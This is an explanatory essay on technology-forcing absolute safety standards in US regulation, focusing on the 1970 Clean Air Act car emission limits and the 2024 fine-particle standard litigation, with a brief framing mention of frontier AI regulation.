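# Technology-forcing absolute safety standards: whether they drive invention or give way, and whether they suit frontier AI

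## Absolute standards, feasibility standards and technology-forcing

In the *Clean Air Amendments of 1970*, the U.S. Congress ordered car makers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by at least 90%, starting with the 1975 models, and to cut nitrogen oxides by at least 90%, starting with the 1976 models. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) reports that no technology for meeting those limits existed when the law passed.

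Economists call a standard technology-forcing when existing technology cannot meet it at the time lawmakers adopt it, and they intend firms to develop technology that can. Some statutes also forbid the regulator to weigh the level of protection against the cost of compliance. The question is whether firms then invent what the law requires or wait until the legislature gives way. The same question arises for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them), where some proposals would require safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build.

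Most of the evidence comes from American law, much of it from the 1970 Clean Air Act. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2019) describes the Act as the first environmental law to give the federal government a serious regulatory role, and as a model for later laws in the United States and abroad.

### Four ways to set a level

A legislature that wants to protect people from a hazard has to tell the regulator how much protection to require. American statutes do this in roughly four ways.

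A regulator setting an absolute standard considers the protection it must give, not its cost or feasibility. Congress told the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on common air pollutants that are "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety". The instruction does not mention cost, and the Supreme Court later held that the Administrator therefore may not consider it. An absolute standard need not require zero risk, since the Administrator still has to judge what margin is adequate. The strictest kind is a zero-risk rule, which permits no known risk of the specified kind.

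A feasibility standard is as strict as the regulated industry can technically and economically meet. In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, Keating (2018) describes it as reducing risk as far as possible "without killing the activity in question". Such a standard can still leave people at risk, as the American limit on cotton dust shows. Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung. In the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, Congress told the Secretary of Labor to protect workers from such harm "to the extent feasible". In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set a limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air for yarn making. It expected 13% of yarn workers to have at least the mildest grade of the disease at that limit. OSHA rejected the textile union's request for a limit of 100 micrograms because it judged that the industry could not technically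 meet it. It also rejected the industry's request for 500 micrograms, at which it expected 25% of yarn workers to fall ill.

The manufacturers went to court, arguing that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the rule's costs and its benefits. Writing for the Supreme Court, Justice Brennan (1981) rejected that argument in *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan*. He wrote that "feasible" meant "capable of being done", and that Congress had already balanced costs and benefits by placing workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable.

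Cost still matters under such a statute. Driesen's *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* (2005) describes how the regulator identifies technologies that might reduce the hazard, works out what level each would achieve, and estimates what each would cost. The regulator then compares the cost with the industry's earnings and assets to see whether plants would close on a wide scale. It does not put a value on the illness avoided at any stage.

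Under a cost-benefit standard, the regulator tightens a rule only until the benefits of further strictness no longer justify its costs. Brennan quoted a 1978 law on offshore drilling that requires the best and safest feasible technologies except where their incremental benefits are "clearly insufficient to justify the incremental costs". *At Risk with No Benefit* (Waisman 2026) explains that agencies compare deaths with dollars by using a figure called the value of a statistical life. *The Missing Element of Environmental Cost Benefit Analysis* (Coplan 2018) takes as its model case the limit on arsenic in drinking water, where EPA accepted some deaths and illnesses from lung and bladder cancer to spare water suppliers an excessive cost. The cotton dust rule also left people ill, but the reason was that mills could not do better, not that the benefits of a stricter limit failed to justify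 its cost.

A technology-based standard is based on what identified equipment, or the best existing performers, already achieve. For new factories and power plants, Congress told the Administrator to base the limit on the "best system of emission reduction" that had been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. Such rules rarely prescribe a device. Driesen points out that the agency usually publishes a numerical limit based on a model technology and lets firms meet it by other means.

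| Type of standard | Statutory example | What the regulator may consider when choosing the level |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Clean Air Act, national air quality standards (1970) | Health evidence and a margin of safety; not cost or feasibility |
| Feasibility | Occupational Safety and Health Act, toxic materials (1970) | Health evidence, then what the industry can technically do and afford |
| Cost-benefit | Safe Drinking Water Act, arsenic limit | Illness and death avoided, weighed against compliance cost |
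| Technology-based | Clean Air Act, new factories and power plants (1970) | Performance of demonstrated systems, and their cost |

The boundary between feasibility and technology-based standards is blurry. Driesen treats feasibility as the central idea behind most technology-based law, and the Center for Progressive Reform, a group of pro-regulation scholars, uses the two labels interchangeably. The two approaches often produce the same limit, but they are still worth distinguishing by where the regulator starts. To set a feasibility standard, the regulator starts from the harm and tightens the limit until the industry can go no further, whereas to set a technology-based standard it starts from the equipment.

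### Cost and present technology are separate matters

A standard that ignores cost does not necessarily exceed present technology, but the two properties are easy to confuse because the 1970 car provision had both. Congress estimated how much car emissions had to fall for the air to be healthy and wrote that figure into the law, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* by MECA, the trade association of emission-control makers. Congress did not factor in cost or the state of engineering.

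But a regulator can force technology while counting cost. In the same Act, Congress gave the Administrator a general power over vehicle emissions, but required the Administrator to allow enough time for "the development and application of the requisite technology" and to consider the cost of compliance within that time. A standard can also exclude cost without forcing technology. A national air quality limit requires no invention in a region whose air is already cleaner than the limit, and there were enough such regions that Congress added a programme to protect them in 1977 (Congressional Research Service, 2020). A limit that EPA bases on equipment already in routine use, after considering its price, neither forces technology nor excludes cost.

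In practice, the two properties may be less independent than they seem. Driesen finds that American courts often described feasibility statutes as technology-forcing but then required agencies to prove that suitable technology was available, so agencies relied on test results from existing equipment. He cites a 1977 study in which the legal scholar D. Bruce La Pierre concluded that technology-based rules had given firms no incentive for major innovation. He also cites a 1979 *Yale Law Journal* note on scrubbers, the devices that remove sulphur from power-plant smoke. The note traced almost all private scrubber demonstrations before 1976 to state plans for meeting the health-based air standards. EPA later used the results to set its technology-based limits for new plants. On this account, the absolute standard prompted the invention and the technology-based one then spread it. This evidence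 is suggestive rather than conclusive, because it consists of lawyers' interpretations of a single decade and there is no way to observe what would have happened without the health standards.

### The five parts of a statute

Any statute of this kind has a level, a deadline, parties who must comply, a sanction, and exits. An exit is any lawful way out of the standard, such as an extension, suspension, waiver, permit or exemption.

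For cars, Congress required a 90% cut in emissions, with deadlines in model years 1975 and 1976. Manufacturers were responsible for meeting the standard and needed an EPA certificate before they could sell a new vehicle. Each vehicle sold without one was a separate offence with a penalty of up to $10,000, so selling 100,000 uncertified cars could in principle have cost a manufacturer $1 billion. The effect of such a penalty on a firm's plans depends on enforcement credibility, which is the probability the firm assigns to the government applying it.

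The exit was narrow. A manufacturer could ask for a suspension of one year, and the Administrator could grant it only on four findings:

- the suspension was essential to the public interest, or to public health and welfare;
- all good-faith efforts to comply had failed;
- the applicant had shown that effective technology was not available in time;
- neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information pointed to technology that would do.

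During the suspended year, the Administrator had to set an interim limit requiring the greatest reduction that available technology could achieve, with cost considered. A feasibility standard therefore temporarily replaced the absolute one.

The parts differ elsewhere in the Act. For common air pollutants, the Administrator had to ignore the state of technology when setting the national limits. The states had the first duty to meet those limits, and each had to write a plan that would do so within three years of EPA's approval. A governor could ask for up to two more years for a region, or one more year for a particular source, and the state of technology was a ground for granting either. For the most dangerous pollutants Congress demanded "an ample margin of safety", which sounds stricter than anything in the car provision, but the President could exempt a plant for two years at a time,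 with no cap on renewals, if the technology was unavailable and national security required the plant to run. How strict such a law is therefore depends on its extensions and exemptions as well as the level it sets. The comparisons below of food-additive law, the Endangered Species Act and the rules proposed for AI use the same five parts.

### Regulator, court and citizen

EPA administers most of the Clean Air Act. It sets the national limits, approves or rejects state plans, tests vehicles, rules on requests for relief from the requirements, and takes violators to court. Under the 1970 Act, a person who knowingly broke a limit on toxic emissions faced a fine of up to $25,000 a day, up to a year in prison, or both.

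In judicial review, parties who dislike a rule ask a federal court to set it aside. The judges check that the agency followed the statute and had evidence for its decision, but they do not set the standard themselves. OSHA's workplace lead rule, a feasibility standard, aimed to keep workers' blood at or below 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams, although the agency had evidence that some reproductive harm might begin below 30. In *United Steelworkers of America v. F Marshall* (1980), the D.C. Circuit asked only whether the agency's numbers lay within a "zone of reasonableness", and found that they did. The court upheld most of the rule but sent it back for certain industries because OSHA had not adequately shown that they could comply (OSHA, 1981). Six industries were still contesting the revised findings before the D.C. Circuit (1991) eleven years after the original ruling.

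Firms cannot challenge the level of an absolute standard as infeasible, because feasibility is not a ground for choosing it. They can still argue infeasibility when they seek relief from the standard, such as a suspension. When Congress listed the EPA actions that firms could challenge by petition in the D.C. Circuit, it left out the 90% car standards but included the decisions on whether to suspend them.

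Citizen suits counter lax enforcement. Under the 1970 Act any person may sue a polluter who breaks an emission limit, or sue the Administrator for failing to perform a duty that the statute makes compulsory. An agency that lets a deadline pass therefore risks being taken to court. The plaintiff must usually give 60 days' notice, and cannot bring a separate suit against a polluter whom the government is already diligently prosecuting. The court may award costs, including lawyers' fees. Citizens can enforce emission limits, compliance timetables and fuel controls, but Congress did not list the air quality standard itself, so a resident of a smoggy city can sue over a factory's missed timetable but not simply because the air is bad.

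### What "unrealisable" can mean

Critics of strict standards often call them unrealisable, and the word covers outcomes that call for different evidence.

A standard may never be met, but showing this requires measurements over a long period and clarity about which standard failed. Cars can meet a product standard, such as an emission limit, while the city around them stays polluted and misses its air quality goal. EPA reports that growth in the number of vehicles and the miles people drove offset a large portion of the reductions from vehicle controls.

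Firms may also meet a standard late. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the 1970 car emission rules with a 1969 federal mandate for airbags. The EPA forced manufacturers to adopt catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases chemically, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to politics and to how regulators carried out the mandates, and they reject the explanation that airbags were more complex or expensive. If they are right, a long delay is weak evidence that the engineering was impossible.

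The third possibility is formal relaxation, in which the legislature or agency changes the standard before anyone has to break it. In the later text of the car provision, the U.S. Congress required the 90% hydrocarbon cut from model year 1980 instead of 1975, and set a looser carbon monoxide limit of 7.0 grams per mile for 1980. Only the date of the hydrocarbon cut changed, so a historian could fairly describe this as either relaxation or late success. One cannot tell which from the compliance record alone, because a manufacturer that meets a postponed deadline has violated nothing. One has to compare what firms achieved with the level and date in the original statute.

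## How a safety level is set when cost may not count

Congress wrote the 90% cut in car emissions into the statute. For common air pollutants, it let EPA's Administrator choose the number but prescribed how to choose it. EPA sets these national standards for six pollutants, including particulate matter, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026). A primary standard protects health, and a secondary one protects public welfare, including crops and visibility. The primary standard for fine particles, which EPA tightened in 2024, is a useful example because its opponents contested almost every step in setting it.

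### From the science to a number

The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the ruling on that standard, describes how the EPA sets such standards. The Administrator lists a pollutant and publishes "air quality criteria" for it, which are a survey of the evidence. Congress requires the criteria to reflect the latest scientific knowledge of every identifiable effect on health or welfare. EPA staff compile the survey in an Integrated Science Assessment, then write a policy assessment of the limits it might support. A panel of outside experts, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, reviews the criteria and the existing standard and recommends changes. The Administrator proposes a standard, takes public comment and decides. The Administrator must explain any important departure from the panel's advice, but the panel has no veto. Congress requires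 a thorough review at least every five years.

The 1970 Act requires the Administrator to set the standard at the level "requisite" to protect public health, with an adequate margin of safety. The Supreme Court has read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor more lenient than necessary. EPA treats how to provide the margin of safety as a policy choice for the Administrator.

Only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges to these standards. Its judges defer heavily to the agency on scientific evidence, and they will uphold a number even if the same record could have supported another. In the Office of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, a request for Supreme Court review, the states that fought the 2024 standard claim that the D.C. Circuit has never struck down a tightening of a primary standard as unreasonable. The states have a reason to stress this, but it is consistent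 with how that court describes its own role.

### How the courts shut cost out

The ban on considering cost rests on a line of cases that began with *Lead Industries Association v. EPA* (1980). Lead producers argued that EPA should have considered the economic and technical feasibility of its air standard for lead. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, reasoning that when Congress tells an agency to consider only certain factors, the agency may not add others.

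The Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), a challenge to EPA's 1997 standards for ozone and fine particles. Justice Scalia wrote that the section on primary standards "unambiguously bars cost considerations". The challengers pointed to another provision that requires the advisory panel to report on the economic effects of strategies for meeting the standards. Scalia answered that Congress wanted this advice so that EPA could help the states carry out the standards, and that it had no bearing on their level. The Court also rejected the argument that Congress had unconstitutionally given away its legislative power by leaving EPA too much discretion.

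Justice Breyer agreed that cost could not count, but for different reasons. Although he thought courts should normally let regulators weigh costs when a statute does not mention them, the history of the Clean Air Act persuaded him that Congress had ruled this out. The Act's sponsors meant to force technology and accepted that industry might have to do what then seemed impossible. He also reasoned that estimates of compliance cost are of limited use under such a law because they depend on the price of technology that nobody has yet invented, and disputes over them can drag on.

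Breyer wrote that the Act still does not require EPA to remove every health risk, however slight, at any price, to the point of "deindustrialization". In his view, what is "requisite" depends partly on how much risk of a given kind the public ordinarily tolerates. Opponents of the 2024 standard quoted this passage to argue for considering cost. The D.C. Circuit replied that Breyer had agreed with the majority on cost and that his separate opinion was not binding in any case.

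In *Murray Energy Corp. v. EPA* (2019), the challengers argued that EPA may only set standards that areas can attain, which is a separate objection from cost. The D.C. Circuit found that Congress had foreseen that some states might fail, and had chosen to let EPA relax enforcement case by case instead of weakening the national standard. EPA may therefore consider attainability when it enforces a standard but not when it sets one.

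### Fine particles: from 12 to 9

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. EPA first set an annual limit for them in 1997, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air, and cut it to 12 in 2013. The Administrator kept it at 12 in December 2020, and his successor lowered it to 9 in 2024.

The two Administrators applied the same statutory sentence to heavily overlapping evidence. Both relied on epidemiological studies, which compare death and illness among people who breathe different amounts of the particles. Each study reports a mean concentration for the places and years it covers. In 2020 the Administrator averaged those means and got 13.5. The existing limit was already below that, and he thought the studies were too uncertain to justify lowering it further. In 2024 the Administrator looked instead at the key study with the lowest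 mean, 9.3, and set the limit just below it.

How much the science had changed in between is disputed. According to the Office of the Kentucky Attorney General, EPA had only two new studies based on ground monitors, and only one of them reported a mean below 12. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the new work, some of which better accounted for other possible causes of the illnesses. It also noted that the advisory panel had changed its view. The panel had split before the 2020 decision, but when it reviewed the evidence again, with mostly new members, it agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. A majority recommended 8 to 10 and a minority 10 to 11. One of the two members who served both times had earlier supported 12 and changed position.

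Industry groups asked why the Administrator had not chosen 10, the one number both camps on the panel could accept. EPA's own analysis suggested that a limit of 10.7 to 11.0 would generally keep people's exposure below the level with the strongest evidence of harm. The Administrator answered that he wanted to protect people living where concentrations are highest, not just the average resident. The court accepted this, but said the record could also have supported numbers other than 9.

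EPA estimated the standard's costs and benefits, although the Administrator could not use them to choose the limit. It projected that the new standard would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and 290,000 lost workdays in 2032, with net benefits of up to $46 billion, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump EPA Bid to Abandon Biden Soot Pollution Rule*. The Allegheny Front's *What a court ruling on upholding a Biden-era air quality standard means* (2026) gives EPA's estimate as $77 in health costs saved for every dollar spent. Together, these figures imply a cost of about $600 million a year. EPA under President Trump now opposes the rule because of its cost, but its own estimate is lower, at about $470 million.

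If these estimates are roughly right, a regulator who was free to weigh costs would not have stayed at 12 either. We can't tell from them where such a regulator would have stopped, because the return of 77 to 1 is for the whole step from 12 to 9, and the return on the last microgram could be very different. Industry also argued that EPA had overstated the benefits by assuming that no area had air cleaner than the old limit, when most did. The court considered it reasonable to assume that, without a new standard, areas would in future only just meet the old one.

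### The ruling of June 2026

In November 2025 EPA stopped defending its own rule and asked the D.C. Circuit to annul it, partly because the previous Administrator had ignored cost. The court refused on 26 June 2026 and rejected all the challenges.

The industry challengers had tried to get around *Whitman* by splitting the decision in two. They conceded that EPA could disregard cost when it picks the number, but argued that it must consider cost earlier, when it decides whether to revise a standard, because Congress provided for revisions "as may be appropriate". In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), a case about another part of the Act, the Supreme Court had held that "appropriate" requires some attention to cost. Judge Ginsburg replied that in this section Congress had tied "appropriate" to the protection of health, and that considering cost would have the same forbidden effect at either stage.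 This seems right in practice, because an agency that can decline to revise a standard because of cost can keep the old number for that reason.

The other main dispute was whether EPA could revise the standard before its next five-year review was due, using only a partial update of the science. The court held that an early revision does not need the thorough review. The law firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that an EPA that wants a looser limit could use the same procedure. Any new limit would still have to satisfy the health test.

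On 28 August 2026, 25 states and a coalition of business groups asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Four justices must vote to take it (Chemnick, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*, 2026), and both petitions were still pending in early October. The petitioners ask whether an early revision needs a thorough review, and whether EPA must consider cost before deciding to make one. They do not ask the Court to overrule *Whitman*, so even if they won on both questions, EPA still could not consider cost in its scheduled five-year reviews.

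### A pollutant with no safe level

Fine particles are a no-threshold pollutant: scientists know of no exposure above zero that is harmless. If a standard based on health alone counted every harm, the only defensible level would be zero, which no state could reach. Wildland fires alone account for 44% of fine particles, according to an EPA figure cited by the Office of the Kentucky Attorney General. EPA says the Act does not require zero risk, and the Supreme Court said in *Whitman* that such pollutants call for "judgments of degree", but neither statement supplies a number.

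In both 2013 and 2024, EPA used the strength of the evidence to decide how low to set the limit. Most of a study's data usually lie near its mean concentration, so the link with illness is most certain there and less certain at lower concentrations. The 2013 limit of 12 was just below the means of the main studies, which ran from 12.8 to 14.8. The 2024 limit of 9 was just below a mean of 9.3. The method is coherent, and the courts have upheld it several times, but it identifies where researchers become less confident, and people may still get ill at concentrations below that point.

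That point also moves down as the air gets cleaner. Average concentrations across the United States fell from 13.5 to 7.6 micrograms over the first two decades of the century. Epidemiologists who study people breathing the cleaner air will report lower means, and if they still find an association with illness, the same method will lead to a limit below 9. Firms may therefore meet a standard and then face a stricter one, based on evidence that could not have existed until the air improved. For a firm deciding whether to invest in new controls, the current limit may matter less than the prospect of stricter ones.

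The states warn that a future Administrator who believed no amount of PM2.5 to be safe could set the limit at zero. Under *Murray Energy*, opponents could not challenge that limit as unattainable. They would have to show that it was stricter than public health requires, which is difficult for a pollutant with no known safe level. Their best argument would probably be Breyer's, that protecting public health does not require eliminating risks the public ordinarily accepts. That would give a court grounds to reject zero, but it would not help much in choosing between limits of 8 and 10 micrograms per cubic meter.

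### Whether cost enters anyway

Some critics conclude that cost must be influencing the decision without being acknowledged. The evidence does not single out a number, and the Administrator may not mention cost, so an Administrator worried about cost can present that worry as caution about weak studies. The Office of the Kentucky Attorney General comes close to this criticism when it complains that how future Administrators use their judgment is "for EPA alone to know". If the critics are right, a drawback of the ban is that outsiders cannot challenge a cost estimate that never appears in the record.

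It is hard to tell how often this happens. In 2020 the Administrator stressed the uncertainties in the studies, and in 2024, under a new president, his successor gave those uncertainties less weight. Hidden concern about cost in 2020 would explain the difference, but so would an honest disagreement about epidemiology. There is better evidence that cost has affected whether EPA revises a standard at all. The agency began reconsidering its ozone standard in 2009 and shelved the work in September 2011, when President Obama said he wanted to reduce regulatory burdens while the economy recovered. Cost was certainly a factor in that decision, but the president said so publicly.

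Defenders of the ban reply that states can properly consider cost later, when they plan how to comply. After EPA designates the areas that exceed the limit, each state with such areas has 18 months to write a plan for them. The plan must use "reasonably available" control measures and technology, and what is reasonable can depend on cost. States have about six years to meet the new limit, according to The Allegheny Front. A monitor near U.S. Steel's coke works at Clairton, outside Pittsburgh, averaged 10.1 micrograms from 2023 to 2025, so Pennsylvania might have to decide whether to require better controls there or the replacement of old, leaking equipment. The state could publicly compare the cost of each option, but it could not decide that 10.1 was an acceptable level.

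Considering cost at the planning stage addresses only part of the criticism. It can change who cuts emissions, how and how quickly, but not the target. Some costs also begin before any plan exists, because EPA applied the new limit immediately to construction permits, including applications already under way.

Opponents add that planning cannot help where the pollution is beyond a state's control. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA's Air Rule* (2026) attributes over 84% of particulate emissions to diffuse sources such as wildfires, construction and road dust. Shapiro and Burrus's *Amicus Brief*, which summarizes the Manhattan Institute's argument to the Supreme Court, concludes that many parts of the country cannot possibly comply. National shares of emissions are weak evidence for that, because compliance depends on the air at particular monitors.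 A state can also ask EPA to disregard readings that wildfire smoke has raised, although the petitioning states count the paperwork among their costs. When Pennsylvania reported to EPA in March 2025, it expected Lancaster and the Harrisburg area to exceed the new limit, but both averaged 9.0 from 2023 to 2025, just within it.

No state has yet had to write a plan for an area that exceeds the new limit, because EPA missed its February 2026 deadline for designating those areas. A court has given EPA until 6 February 2027 to designate them.

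## The 1970 car emission standards: invention under a deadline

A national air quality standard leaves the states to decide who must cut emissions. For cars, Congress made that decision itself in 1970.

### From a health goal to grams per mile

Cars were an obvious target. *The Clean Air Amendments of 1970* (Greco, 1971) reproduces federal estimates for 1968 in which transport emitted 64 million of the country's 100 million tons of carbon monoxide, about half of the hydrocarbons (unburned or partly burned fuel), and two-fifths of the nitrogen oxides.

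Since 1965 the federal health department had been able to limit car emissions, but only as far as existing technology allowed. Judge Leventhal recounts how little this achieved in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The health secretary complained in 1967 that control technology had "tended to meander along" until regulation sped it up. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers for conspiring to delay emission-control devices.

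Federal scientists derived the 90% figure from a simple proportion. They took the worst concentrations measured in large cities, allowed for growth in traffic, and compared the result with the concentration they thought safe. They assumed that concentrations would fall in proportion to emissions, so if a city's air held ten times the safe amount of carbon monoxide, its cars had to emit a tenth as much. The calculation used no information about engines, but it depended on good air measurements. In 1973 EPA found that its method of measuring nitrogen dioxide had overstated concentrations, which weakened the health case for the cut in nitrogen oxides but not for the cuts in the other two pollutants.

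The final limits, in grams per mile, were 0.41 for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. The cars of 1970 already had some emission controls. Compared with a car that had none, the law required cuts of about 95% in hydrocarbons and 96% in carbon monoxide.

### The refusal of 1972

Henry Ford II said that the timetable would require "suspension of most U.S. automotive operations", according to Time's *Environment* column. In the spring of 1972, Ford, General Motors, Chrysler, International Harvester and Volvo applied to suspend the standards for one year, as the Act allowed. EPA's Administrator, William Ruckelshaus, had 60 days to decide whether technology was available for cars that would go into production in 1974.

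Nobody had a clear view of the state of the art in emission controls. An antitrust settlement had barred the carmakers from sharing research on them since 1969. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that EPA filled this gap through its assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975. In 1972 the carmakers and their suppliers, many of them under subpoena, gave EPA results from 500 test vehicles. Only one had met the limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles, the distance over which the law required cars to stay within them.

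Ruckelshaus therefore had to predict what cars would emit at 50,000 miles. His staff multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. They also adjusted for lead in the fuel, for differences between prototypes and production cars, and for one replacement of the catalyst. Small changes in these assumptions could decide the result. A car emitting 0.25 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles would pass with a deterioration factor of 1.6 but fail with a factor of 1.7. The staff also took General Motors cars that had no converter and calculated how they would perform with one that other firms, mainly Ford, had tested.

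On 12 May 1972 Ruckelshaus refused all five applications because the companies had not shown that the technology was unavailable. In January, however, the National Academy of Sciences had reported that the necessary technology was not available at that time, although the larger manufacturers might meet the standards if EPA let them replace catalysts, average emissions across cars and rely on low-lead fuel.

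### International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus

The four American companies challenged the refusal in the D.C. Circuit. They argued that technology was "available" only if it existed when they applied. Judge Leventhal rejected this because engineers could keep improving their designs during the two years it took to tool up a factory. But he required EPA to give a reasoned basis for its projections.

He then compared the two mistakes EPA might make. If it suspended the standard and the technology turned out to be ready, the environmental harm would be modest, because the 1974 limits already required cuts of 80% in hydrocarbons and 69% in carbon monoxide from uncontrolled levels. A strict limit might even increase pollution if buyers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones. If EPA refused a suspension and the technology was not ready, the economic damage could be grave.

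George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, had drawn the opposite conclusion. He said EPA could correct a mistaken refusal later by relaxing the standard, but probably could not withdraw a mistaken suspension. Leventhal answered that a late relaxation would hurt any firm that had already tooled up to comply. He also doubted the sanction, because EPA could in theory shut down the industry, but this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised" when about one American job in seven depended on cars.

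In February 1973 the court sent the case back, holding that wrongly refusing a suspension was the greater risk. Congress had excluded cost from the 90% figure, and the suspension clause did not explicitly mention it. The court still considered cost under that clause, as part of the public interest and even as part of whether technology was available.

### The catalytic converter and the interim limits

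The engineering had advanced a good deal by the time Ruckelshaus decided again, on 11 April 1973. His reasoning, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), relied heavily on new tests by General Motors. Six of its cars had completed 50,000 miles, and three of them still met the limits at the end, while two more nearly did. Ruckelshaus thought models accounting for 66% of sales would almost certainly pass certification.

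The leading device was the catalytic converter, an exhaust-system canister containing platinum or a similar metal. Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with oxygen on the metal's surface and leave as carbon dioxide and water. Lead in petrol coats the metal and stops the reaction, so EPA made large petrol stations sell unleaded fuel. Ruckelshaus expected even a mediocre catalyst to destroy 80% of the carbon monoxide and about half of the hydrocarbons passing through it.

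He nevertheless suspended the 1975 limits, mainly because converters would be hard to mass-produce. The industry would need more than ten million in the first year, and neither the carmakers nor their suppliers had made anything like them on that scale. Carmakers were committing money to factories before they had finished designing the part. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted the carmakers' warnings if no one else had agreed with them. But two firms in the converter business gave similar warnings, even though a delay would cost them sales.

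He decided to start in California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. He set limits there that he expected to require a converter on every passenger car, so that each manufacturer would learn to make converters. Elsewhere he set limits that he thought most models could meet without one.

| Limit, grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
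| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit, 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit, 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Final limits under the 1970 Act | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

Few people liked the compromise. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader called it a capitulation to the industry, while Time reported that the carmakers were angry at how tough the interim limits were. In *The auto pollution muddle*, the economist White (1973) expected appeals to the courts and to Congress.

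Converters then spread faster than Ruckelshaus had required, and most 1975 models had one, in California and elsewhere. The Congressional Record of 1975 credits them with achieving 83% of the final goal. This seems to be a mistake, because 83% is the cut from an uncontrolled car to the interim limits, and the final limits required a cut of 95% or more. An 83% cut was still a large improvement in five years.

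### Later relaxations and the three-way catalyst

In June 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, Congress extended the interim limits through 1976 and postponed the final limits to 1977 for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide and to 1978 for nitrogen oxides. In March 1975 EPA suspended the 1977 limits for another year because it feared that converters were giving off sulphuric acid. Three months later President Ford asked Congress to keep the current limits until 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975). Carmakers argued that stricter limits would end some model lines and raise unemployment, and that they needed more time to improve both fuel economy and emissions.

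In August 1977, Congress set new deadlines for the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide standards and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

Nitrogen oxides were the hardest of the three pollutants to control, because a converter has to remove oxygen from them but add it to carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. A three-way catalyst does both at once, provided that the engine takes in almost exactly as much air as it needs to burn its fuel. A sensor measures the oxygen in the exhaust, and an electronic controller continually corrects the fuel supply to keep that balance. Carmakers adopted this system widely in their 1981 models.

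| Original limit, grams per mile | Original model year | Revised model year | Model year met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons, 0.41 | 1975 | 1976, 1977, 1978, then 1980 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide, 3.4 | 1975 | 1976, 1977, 1978, then 1981 | 1981, or up to 1983 for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides, 0.4 | 1976 | 1977, then 1978; replaced by a limit of 1.0 for 1981 | Phased in from 1994 |

The last column gives the first year in which new cars had to meet the original limit to be certified. Histories disagree about the year for carbon monoxide (MECA gives 1983), probably because the 1977 amendments let EPA waive the limit for particular models in 1981 and 1982.

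The original hydrocarbon limit therefore took effect five years late. The nitrogen oxide limit took effect eighteen years late, and only because Congress reinstated it in 1990. Engineering explains some of the delay, but Congress had also stopped requiring 0.4 grams in the meantime, so we can infer little from the date about when carmakers could have met that limit.

### What the patents show

The sequence of laws suggests the deadline caused the invention, but carmakers might have invented at the same rate without it. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) tested this with patents in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*. They searched US patent records by keyword and technical class, then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results. This left 2,098 successful applications by firms between 1970 and 1998, which they dated by year of application.

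Patenting rose sharply in the early 1970s and fell from the middle of the decade. It stayed below 50 applications a year until the late 1980s, when it began to climb again. The researchers measured the law's strictness using official estimates of what emission-control devices cost per car. They estimated how patenting varied with the previous year's cost in each of seven periods, controlling for the total number of car patents.

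Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the years around the two strictest laws. The estimated effect was about twenty times as large in the first period as in the second. In 1978–81, just after Congress relaxed the standards, the relationship was weakly negative. The total number of car patents did not explain the pattern, so a general boom in car technology is an unlikely cause.

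The study also offers only thin evidence that strict American rules gave American firms a lead over foreign ones. After the researchers controlled for foreign patents, the effect for American firms in 1970–73 was significant only at the 10% level, and it lost significance when they averaged costs over three years. In the published version, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011) describe the lead as temporary.

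Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, as the researchers acknowledge, because firms do not patent everything and many patents are trivial. The cost of a device is also an awkward measure of a standard's strictness, because it depends partly on how well engineers have solved the problem. The main model estimates a separate effect for each of seven periods from only about thirty yearly totals. Every firm in the study sold into the same regulated market, so there are no unregulated carmakers to compare them with. The researchers also don't know whether the firms took money from other research to pay for emissions research.

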